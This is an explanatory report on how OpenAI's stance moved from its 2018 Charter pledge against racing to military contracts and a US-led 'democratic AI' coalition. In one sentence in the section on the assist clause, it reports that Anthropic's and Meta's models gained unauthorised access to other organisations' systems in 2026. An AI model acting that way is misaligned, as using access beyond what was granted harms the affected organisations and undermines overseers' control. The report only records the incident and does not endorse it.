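# How OpenAI moved from avoiding an AI race to backing US-led "democratic AI"

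## What the 2018 Charter promised about racing, and what became of the promise

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legally stated public purpose. The original non-profit appoints the corporation's directors. OpenAI had first wanted to end the non-profit's oversight but changed course after prompting from two state attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2018 it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically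 valuable work". OpenAI has reworded its mission over the years and eventually dropped the word "safely", according to Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026).

An AI race is a competition between firms or states to build the most capable AI first, under pressure to cut back on safety. OpenAI's founders had Google in mind. Altman wrote in a 2015 email, cited in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, that the founders used the term "AGI dictatorship" for the unique power someone would have if they alone controlled AGI.

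OpenAI's later changes in position concern states much more than firms. In 2024 it dropped its ban on military use and argued for a US-led coalition to keep the lead over authoritarian governments. In 2025 it began offering "democratic AI" infrastructure to other countries. In 2026 it combined its call for US leadership with proposals for shared limits, most recently in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November).

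### The assist clause

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, a date that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives in a history of its AGI language. The OpenAI Charter is a single page of principles, and the passage on racing stands under the heading "Long-term safety". It opens with a worry, that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The remedy is for OpenAI to drop out. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This is the assist clause. (Others call it "stop and assist" or "merge and assist", though the word "merge" appears nowhere in it.)

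The promise applies only to a rival that meets four conditions. It must be value-aligned, which OpenAI did not define but which presumably means sharing the aim that AGI should benefit everyone. It must be safety-conscious, for which OpenAI set no standard. It must be close to AGI, and OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It must also get there "before we do".

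Those last words can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, the clause applies only if the rival is ahead, meaning that it is close to AGI and OpenAI is not. On the looser reading, it applies whenever the rival is close and OpenAI has not yet built AGI, even if the two are equally close. The looser reading fits the worry about racing better, because a close race leaves the least time for precautions, but most people probably read the sentence the stricter way.

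The duty to stop competing and start assisting is large and vague. Stopping competition might mean withdrawing products or only halting the training of new models. Assistance might mean sharing research, staff, computing power or all of OpenAI. The Charter leaves these matters to "case-by-case agreements", which require a willing rival. OpenAI did not name anyone to decide whether the conditions had been met, say what evidence would count, or give outsiders a way to complain. That left the decision to OpenAI, which stood to lose if the clause applied. Some of this vagueness was unavoidable in 2018, when nobody knew what an AGI project would look like, but the "typical" trigger is a probability, which someone would still have to estimate.

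A few lines later, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. In principle, OpenAI could follow both passages by competing at the cutting edge while AGI is distant, then stopping if a trustworthy project is about to build it first. But staying at the cutting edge takes investors and contracts, which make stopping harder.

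### Rival firms and rival countries

The Charter does not mention countries. It uses the word "project" for an effort to build AGI, and in its section on cooperation OpenAI looks forward to "a global community working together to address AGI's global challenges". OpenAI's leaders had already thought about the role of countries, though. In the summer of 2017, according to the New Yorker passages that Mowshowitz reproduces, Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. He never produced the evidence he promised, and now says he does not recall putting it quite that way. Executives also discussed a "countries plan", in which nations would fund OpenAI because each feared being the one that had not. They abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious about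 the plan.

The omission makes OpenAI's later position consistent with the 2018 Charter as far as the assist clause goes. OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned, and one it judged to be serving an authoritarian state would not qualify. OpenAI never promised to step aside for such a project, so it can want democracies to stay ahead of dictatorships without breaking its word.

This consistency is narrow, though. The clause was motivated by a worry about lack of time, and a race between states uses up time just as a race between firms does. The Charter's only remedy for a race between states is a global community that isn't divided by country. More importantly, believing that the United States must lead doesn't release OpenAI from its promise about firms. Its nearest competitors, Anthropic and Google, are both American, so OpenAI could hold that belief and still owe Anthropic its help,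 since the United States would keep its lead if the two companies combined.

### How seriously OpenAI took it

The best evidence from inside OpenAI concerns 2019, when Microsoft was negotiating its first investment in the company. Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the assist clause at the top. Altman agreed to them, but in June, with the deal about to close, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. According to the New Yorker's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

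Much of the story rests on notes by Amodei, a competitor with a grievance, though he took them at the time. The point about Microsoft's veto does not depend on who said what. Even with the veto in place, OpenAI could have stopped competing or shared its research without merging with anyone. But the veto allowed an investor with strong reasons to refuse to block a merger, the most complete form of assistance. Tech Brew, summarising the same investigation, adds that insiders say the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

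Before the 2025 restructuring, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm provided that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes this line.

A merger with a rival came up once, in November 2023. After OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, the directors approached Amodei about combining the company with Anthropic, as Palazzolo reported at the time in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. The idea did not get far, and because it was part of an attempt to recruit Amodei as chief executive, it is weak evidence about whether anyone thought Anthropic was close to AGI.

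Earlier that year, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) had reaffirmed the clause, listing it among the arrangements meant to keep OpenAI's incentives sound, along with the cap on investors' returns and the non-profit's control. It paraphrased the clause more softly than the original, as one about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them", which could cover a joint research programme. It also defined AGI differently, as systems "generally smarter than humans", without the Charter's reference to economic work. The essay warned that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" could do grievous harm to the world, as could a misaligned machine. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than AGI.

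In 2023, OpenAI mostly favoured collective measures against racing. It thought that AGI efforts would probably need to coordinate on slowing down "at critical junctures", and that the most advanced of them might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. In May, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, suggested two ways to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts, or developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. In either case, an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have the power to inspect and audit any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. The proposal did not distinguish between democratic and authoritarian participants.

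These proposals would restrain everyone, not only OpenAI as the assist clause does. They better suit a field with several strong competitors, because if one firm withdraws, the others keep racing. They also require nothing of OpenAI until others sign.

### The argument that a rival had triggered the clause

The Charter's drafters had feared a race between firms, and by 2026 business reporters routinely described one. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blamed the split between them for a "race-like dynamic" towards ever more powerful models.

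In March 2026 a blogger argued in *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* that the charter's trigger for stopping had been met and OpenAI should stop competing. According to daily.dev's summary, the blogger reasoned that Altman's forecasts had moved up until they put AGI roughly two years away, and that OpenAI's flagship models trailed those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards.

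The argument is strongest on closeness to AGI. The forecast of about two years by OpenAI's chief executive matches the Charter's example almost word for word, and the forecasts kept getting shorter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, noted that by September Altman expected OpenAI to have something internally that he "would call AGI" before the end of the year. If OpenAI is that close, a competitor of similar strength can hardly be far off. One could object that "would call AGI" is a looser standard than outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but OpenAI is badly placed to do so because it has loosened the definition itself.

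The blogger's case that a rival is ahead is much weaker. Leaderboards rank released models on particular tests or by users' votes. They do not measure the distance to AGI, and they leave out whatever each laboratory has not released. Altman's forecast was also about OpenAI's own progress, so using it to show that AGI is close weakens the claim that a rival is ahead. The blogger needs the looser reading of "before we do", under which a tie is enough.

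A leaderboard doesn't measure whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. Anthropic is the natural candidate, since Amodei and colleagues founded it after their quarrels with Altman. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic's models, like Meta's, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in 2026. Not For Private Gain acknowledges this while criticising OpenAI for a worse incident. Google, another possible candidate, is the company OpenAI's founders set out to beat. If both companies are ahead of OpenAI, the clause doesn't specify which one to assist.

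Farrow and Marantz made a similar point in the New Yorker, observing that when Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", OpenAI had arguably reached the point at which the Charter called for it to stop competing. Both arguments settle only the question of timing. They don't show that all four conditions held, and no outsider could show this, because OpenAI alone judges alignment and safety. The blogger's wider complaint, that founding ideals had given way to economic incentives, still stands. OpenAI's leaders were announcing that AGI was near, but they did not visibly deliberate over the clause they had written for exactly that situation.

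### "Our principles" and the clause's present standing

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* under its chief executive's name. Altman (2026) lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The statement does not include the Charter's assist clause, and the closest passage is under resilience. There, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious problems of alignment, safety or society, "before proceeding further with our work".

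This is broader than the 2018 promise in two ways: an unsolved problem is enough to trigger it, whoever is ahead, and the partners don't have to meet any requirement about their values. But it is weaker on the central point, because OpenAI would pause and cooperate, then resume competing, and would never hand over the lead. "We commit" has also become "we expect". Altman promises in the same text to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", yet he does not mention the 2018 clause or explain its absence.

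Euronews (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-minded rival. This was a reasonable reading of the new statement, but OpenAI had not deleted the original clause. It was still on the OpenAI Charter page on 24 June, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. (Willison recorded that a different "AGI clause", under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, apparently ended on 27 April.) OpenAI therefore has two public sets of principles. Its June policy agenda mentions only the newer set, describing OpenAI's work as "guided by five core principles" (OpenAI, 2026).

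The old Charter page is still up partly because OpenAI agreed to publish it. Under OpenAI's first restructuring plan, the commitment would have lapsed by default, according to a comparison that Not For Private Gain drew up after the final deal. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) then bound the new corporation to publish the Charter, described there as the principles the corporation "will use to execute the Mission". This gives someone outside OpenAI legal power over the document for the first time, with disputes going to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

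The memorandum binds OpenAI to the Charter only weakly. It requires the non-profit's written approval for some changes and 21 days' notice to the Attorney General for others, such as a new mission or a change of control. Rewording the Charter requires neither. The parties are OpenAI and the Attorney General, so a rival that believed OpenAI owed it assistance would have no evident claim under the memorandum. Another paragraph may be more binding. It requires directors to consider only the mission, and no shareholder's financial interest, on "safety and security issues". If standing down for a rival counts as such an issue, this rule would apply to the decision. OpenAI has not published its view of what the phrase covers. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still holds to the clause, and to describe how it has prepared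 to act on it.

Any such preparation would now have to include antitrust lawyers. *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the three companies were working together on safety that month, which is closer to the collaboration in "Our principles" than to the assist clause. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US law against restraints of trade (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. These are only allegations, but a contract under which one laboratory stopped competing to help another would give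 plaintiffs much clearer evidence of an agreement.

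## The end of the ban on military use and the defence contracts that followed

OpenAI's usage policies, which are separate from its Charter, set out what customers may do with its models. The company can rewrite them whenever it likes. Until 10 January 2024 they banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", with examples including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" that day without announcing it. The new text told users not to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm. The change became widely known through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

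### What the January 2024 rewrite changed

OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. Its spokesperson Niko Felix said it wanted universal principles that people could easily remember, such as "Don't harm others", because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. He later added that OpenAI wanted to take on some national security work, including cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024), OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the word "military" in the old policy ruled out such work. The second reason is more convincing, because readability alone doesn't explain why OpenAI cut three words that anyone could understand.

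The critics The Intercept consulted thought OpenAI had weakened the rule. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked with OpenAI researchers on a paper that flagged the risks of military use, said the new policy replaced a clear prohibition with flexibility and compliance with the law. Much of warfare is lawful, so compliance with the law is a weak limit. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the wording vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected OpenAI to support military operations while avoiding weapons, narrowly defined. She thought this would be disingenuous because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control.

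The ban had been weaker in practice than its wording suggested. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and the Pentagon was already testing OpenAI's models through Microsoft, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* (2026), which relies on reporting by Wired.

The DARPA work involves securing open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. Whether the old text allowed it depends on whether "military" describes the customer or the activity. A ban on military customers would rule the work out, because DARPA belongs to the Defense Department. But OpenAI had put the ban under a heading about physical harm, and fixing software carries little risk of that. The new text allows the work, provided that nobody uses the flaws it uncovers to break into other people's systems.

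The old text probably barred an army from using a model to analyse its documents, although with payroll records there is the same doubt about whether the ban applied to the customer or the activity. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) also disallowed "high risk government decision-making", which might have covered more serious uses. The new text allows the payroll work. It is unclear whether it also allows a model to analyse intelligence reports from which officers pick targets, since the model would help people do harm without doing any itself. Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

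The old text clearly forbade detecting hostile drones, as a military activity with an obvious risk of physical harm. Whether the new text allows it is much harder to judge. Detection itself hurts nobody, but armies detect drones in order to shoot them down, and Felix had said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to destroy property. The answer depends on how much of the process from sensor to interceptor counts as a use of the model. OpenAI had to take a position on this within the year.

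### The October 2024 values and the Anduril partnership

On 24 October 2024, the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI published its position the same day. OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies should continue to lead in AI development, as Altman had argued in an op-ed that July. It named four values to guide its national security work: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. Its product policy and national security teams would check each proposed use against these values and its usage policies.

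The values are too general to settle a hard case. Under safety, for example, OpenAI said that its goal was "to protect people from harm", which doesn't help when an army protects some people by harming others. OpenAI's examples didn't raise this problem. They were the DARPA project, paperwork at the US Agency for International Development and bioscience with Los Alamos National Laboratory, with logistics and translation suggested as future work. But OpenAI also wrote that AI could help "deter adversaries", and deterrence depends on the ability to use force.

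Six weeks later, on 4 December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a US defence company, to improve defences against drones. A counter-drone system has to detect an object in the air, identify it, judge whether it is dangerous and, if so, stop it, for instance by jamming its signals or hitting it with an interceptor. Operators may have only seconds to do this. OpenAI's models would help mainly with the assessment. According to the companies' announcement, published by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the models would rapidly combine time-sensitive data, reduce the burden on operators and give them a better picture of the situation. The companies would train them on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations.

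OpenAI still had a rule against using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. Its leaders told staff that the work with Anduril was purely defensive, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* (2024), which summarises a Washington Post report. Presumably they reasoned that the model only helps a person to judge a threat, and that the target is an unmanned machine on its way to attack soldiers. This reasoning is a fairly good answer to the rule against harming people but a poor one to the rule against destroying property, and it closely matches Suchman's prediction. Military Times (2024) reported that Anduril also had a $250 million contract to supply 500 of its Roadrunner systems, which bring drones down.

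Some employees doubted that OpenAI could confine its models to use against drones, and asked what would prevent their use against aircraft with people on board. They had reason to worry, because the announcement listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats facing US and allied forces. Others complained that the company was playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, while some supported the deal. Executives answered that democratically elected governments needed the best technology and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. A few employees pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

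Emelia Probasco, a former US Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supported the deal in the Washington Post on 23 December. In *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (CSET, 2024), she based her argument on the needs of the armed forces.

The partnership has produced few publicly visible results. In November 2025 the US Army chose Lattice, Anduril's software platform, for counter-drone operations after it guided successful live-fire intercepts, according to OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025). There appears to be no public evidence that OpenAI's models contributed to this, or that the two companies have fielded anything together.

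### From prototypes to classified networks

OpenAI's first large contract directly with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, became public on 16 June 2025. It was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes for both "warfighting and enterprise domains", in the department's words, quoted by OODA Loop. The examples made public at the time were mostly administrative. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025) mentions smoother purchasing and better access to healthcare. Early reports gave July 2026 as the expected end date, but The Intercept later described the contract as running for two years.

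The contract documents, which The Intercept obtained by suing the government, describe a closer relationship. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and take part in simulated crises, as did Anthropic, Google and xAI, which signed similar agreements that summer. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would help refine the companies' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

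In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", which would prevent OpenAI from setting its own limits in the contract. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI accepted this but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, which tends to refuse certain requests. ChatGPT could therefore still refuse some requests that the contract permitted. Anthropic wanted more control, but the Pentagon refused.

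The dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis later that month, when the Pentagon wanted to put the companies' models on its classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February, as Anthropic's talks collapsed, Altman told OpenAI's staff that a deal was emerging, and he announced it a few hours later, Fortune (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from government work. A federal judge overturned the designation in August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one under a different law in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

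OpenAI set out its terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its three "red lines" ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI said it would enforce these limits through software safeguards it controlled, and that its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers would stay involved. The models would also run only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That may be true of a weapon cut off from communications, but a model in a data centre could still choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon.

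The contract wording is weaker than the red lines. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars OpenAI's systems from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It therefore adds no new requirement for human control, and the department writes some of the policies itself. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. The published wording gives a specific date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

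The first version of the surveillance terms barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and that using AI to analyse enough of it could amount to mass surveillance. To address this, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on 2 March that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The new language meets Jain's objection on paper, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave open what happens to data about Americans that the military collects by accident. The additions that Altman posted online did not mention autonomous weapons (see KQ2).

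### The backlash and OpenAI's defence

Before the announcement, 96 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter asking their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on mass surveillance and on killing without human oversight, according to Gizmodo. Afterwards the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote that he didn't think the deal "was worth it". Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). One employee told reporters that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government as it competes with China but thought OpenAI had rushed such an important contract. Altman also called the deal "definitely rushed".

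One of Altman's arguments to staff was that a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, could tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want", according to a transcript quoted in Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* (2026). OpenAI also argues on principle that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the state uses AI. In the national security principles it published that July, OpenAI wrote that these questions belong with "accountable democratic institutions" and should not be left to "a small group of private actors".

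There are good reasons to leave these decisions to government. Nobody elected OpenAI, and even Khlaaf, one of its most persistent critics, worries about companies making decisions in war that belong to states. But this argument doesn't explain why OpenAI should have red lines at all. In practice, OpenAI defers to the government within limits it chose itself, as Anthropic tried to do, and the two companies differ over how much the contract must spell out. The argument also depends on legislators and voters being able to see what they are deciding about. The Intercept had to sue to get the contracts, and the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February agreement.

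This secrecy makes it impossible to settle whether OpenAI agreed to build the Pentagon a model that rarely refuses requests. One version of the contract, in papers released to The Intercept, called for "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording and dropped it when OpenAI objected. The Pentagon also denies that the wording is in any active contract. However, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text. The papers are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a more compliant model, but they don't do much to show that OpenAI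 agreed to build one. The dispute matters because a contract that allows all lawful uses relies heavily on the model's refusals to limit what the military does with it.

### The rule at the end of 2026

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the July principles apply to its existing Pentagon work as well as to new partnerships. They exclude mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, and high-stakes decisions made without "appropriate human judgment", including decisions to use force. OpenAI no longer thinks it should draw a categorical line between offence and defence, although its executives had relied on that distinction to reassure staff about Anduril. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed" but call for closer scrutiny.

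OpenAI describes its February restrictions as consistent with its July principles, but the two are hard to reconcile on autonomous weapons. In February it ruled out directing such weapons altogether. The July principles don't require a person to approve each action, as long as people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. A weapon that picked its own targets within those constraints would seem to violate the February restrictions but could satisfy the July principles.

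In August, OpenAI promised in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) to provide $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products to public bodies that oversee governments' use of AI. This could help inspectors who already have access to the classified records, but it does not give anyone else access.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are stricter as written than the January 2024 text. They prohibit the "development, procurement, or use" of weapons, and they prohibit use for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose "without our review and approval". Securing software for DARPA, reading an army's documents and detecting hostile drones would now all seem to need OpenAI's permission. The weapons wording was already there when OpenAI signed the classified agreement. But OpenAI can grant chosen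 partners exceptions case by case. It expects these decisions to build up into a kind of "case law", which it has promised to share within the company.

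## The argument for a US-led coalition, from 2024 to the slowdown proposals of 2026

When OpenAI's executives defended military work to their staff, they relied on a broader claim: that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Altman, in *Who will control the future of AI?*, made the fullest case for it. The Washington Post published this op-ed on 25 July 2024. Altman called what he wanted to prevail "democratic AI", meaning AI built and used in line with democratic principles, and contrasted it with "authoritarian AI". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

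1. AI will give great power to whoever leads in it.
2. The future of AI will be either democratic, with the United States and its allies spreading the benefits, or authoritarian, with hostile regimes using AI to entrench and extend their power.
3. The United States leads today but could lose its lead.
4. So a US-led coalition of like-minded countries must keep the lead, and must act now.

Altman supported the first premise by quoting Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race between states will "become the ruler of the world". He supported the third by citing China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. He warned that if authoritarian governments got ahead, they would make foreign companies hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build better cyberweapons.

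Some of these harms have little to do with who leads. A government can spy on its citizens with a model a year behind the best one. Cyberweapons are a better reason to care about the lead, because an attack's success depends on the defences it meets. The conclusion also leaves open how large the lead should be and how fast the coalition should move to keep it. The op-ed does not mention the risk, raised in the Charter, of a race without time for precautions.

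### What Altman asked for

One of Altman's four proposals was for companies and the government to develop defences against hackers who might steal training data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies would have to do some of the work, but OpenAI would also get government help in protecting its most valuable property.

He asked policymakers to work with companies to build far more data centres and power plants. This would give OpenAI more of the computing power it needs to train and sell its models. He told Axios that state governments also had to do more about power, water and manufacturing.

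"Commercial diplomacy" meant clear rules on exports and foreign investment, including which chips, data and code American companies could place in data centres abroad. The government would use access to American technology to draw countries into the coalition. OpenAI would get foreign customers and know in advance what it could sell them.

The fourth proposal, for global norms, was the least definite. Altman mentioned a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a network of national AI safety institutes with an investment fund attached, and a body like ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names. He also said the work would require engaging with China. He did not choose among these options or propose any rule that OpenAI would have to obey.

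### The case against China in March 2025

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), responded to the Trump administration's request for advice on an AI Action Plan. Altman had written about authoritarian regimes in general, but Lehane wrote almost entirely about the Chinese Communist Party and wanted the plan to ensure that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI".

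His main evidence was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had just shown, he thought, that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He conceded that R1 was at best equal to several US models. He called DeepSeek "state-controlled" without offering evidence of control. His more careful claim was that the Party could compel DeepSeek to alter its models or hand over users' data. That worry is reasonable for DeepSeek's own service. When a customer runs a downloaded copy on its own servers, there is less reason to worry about data, though tampering with the model would still be possible.

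Lehane wanted to keep the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation on exports of advanced chips, but move more countries into the top tier, where they would face no national cap on computing power. The middle tier would hold only countries with a record of letting restricted chips leak. China and a few aligned states would form the bottom tier, with no access to "democratic AI". To reach the top tier, a country had to pose little risk of passing chips on and commit to using AI in ways that "promote more freedoms for their citizens", but it did not have to be a democracy. In the same passage, Lehane described the market as the whole world "less the PRC and its few allies".

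He suggested that data centres in top-tier countries might have to exclude Chinese equipment, along with models that violate privacy or create security risks, but he did not ask for a general ban on Chinese models. He did propose coordinated global bans on Huawei's chips.

Lehane also wanted to exempt companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, if they volunteered to work with the federal government on testing and security. He counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and argued that they helped China, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He acknowledged in a footnote that Congress would have to pass the exemption.

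Lehane made a similar argument about copyright, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on anything while American ones could not rely on fair use. OpenAI was fighting copyright suits at the time. The comparison with China may be right, but the same argument would justify lifting almost any rule that binds American companies and not Chinese ones, including safety rules.

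### Objections to the argument

The weakest line in the op-ed is "There is no third option," because other outcomes are possible. A company could end up with the power instead of a state. People could lose control of AI altogether, whichever country built it. Rival states could agree on common rules. A democracy could use AI to watch its own citizens, which was the fear behind the dispute over OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Altman later described the dangers differently. In September 2026 he named two to the UN Security Council: the loss of control to AI and the concentration of power in too few hands (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). A dictatorship, a company or an elected government could bring about the second.

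Altman could reply that somebody will lead, and that he was writing about who. He needs only the weaker premise that an authoritarian lead would be worse than a democratic one, which most of his readers would grant. But that premise supports only a weaker conclusion, that democracies have a reason to prefer being ahead, which they would have to weigh against the danger of going too fast.

GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* quotes two other critics. Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought Altman wanted to make the AI industry a "national champion", so essential to American power that the government should subsidise it. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell pointed out that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies but not about the companies taking it from the people who created it. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's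 AI Governance Op-Ed* dismissed the safety component of his proposal as "vaporware", because he asked for investment now but offered only vague ideas about a later international body.

OpenAI's argument could be sound even though it served the company's interests. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted binding safety law, agreed with Altman about the need for cybersecurity and clear export controls. Export controls also ruled out some possible customers for OpenAI. But the critics were right that OpenAI was more concrete about the policies that would help it than about those that might restrain it. OpenAI made this imbalance worse in its 2025 filing by asking for testing to be voluntary, with protection from state law as the reward.

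The deepest objection is that talk of a race helps to cause one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised it in 2018, the year of the Charter. If American leaders believe that China is racing, they speed up and withhold chips. Chinese leaders see this and do the same, and each side takes the other's response as proof that it was right. Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further, concluding that the story of China being locked in a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contains a similar argument, that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies, some of which use the Chinese threat to win favourable policies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that a race to AGI had begun by then, but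 notes that the rhetoric was moving that way.

OpenAI has two replies. The first is that China did announce a goal of world leadership in AI, and DeepSeek narrowed the gap regardless of what Altman wrote. The second is that Washington was already concerned about China without Altman's warnings. Journalists quoted in *The three main doctrines* recalled that every private conversation with President Biden's senior advisers came back to China. Neither reply fully answers the objection. A country can want to lead an industry without racing to build AGI, and officials who already fear a rival are the people most likely to act on a warning about it. But the critics can more easily show that the story was useful to OpenAI than that it made China speed up, because they lack evidence that OpenAI's words changed anything in Beijing.

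### A different use for the American lead

OpenAI had never entirely dropped the idea of collective restraint. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), it asked whether the whole field should slow down at some point. In 2026 the idea became central to its policy, and China's place in that policy changed.

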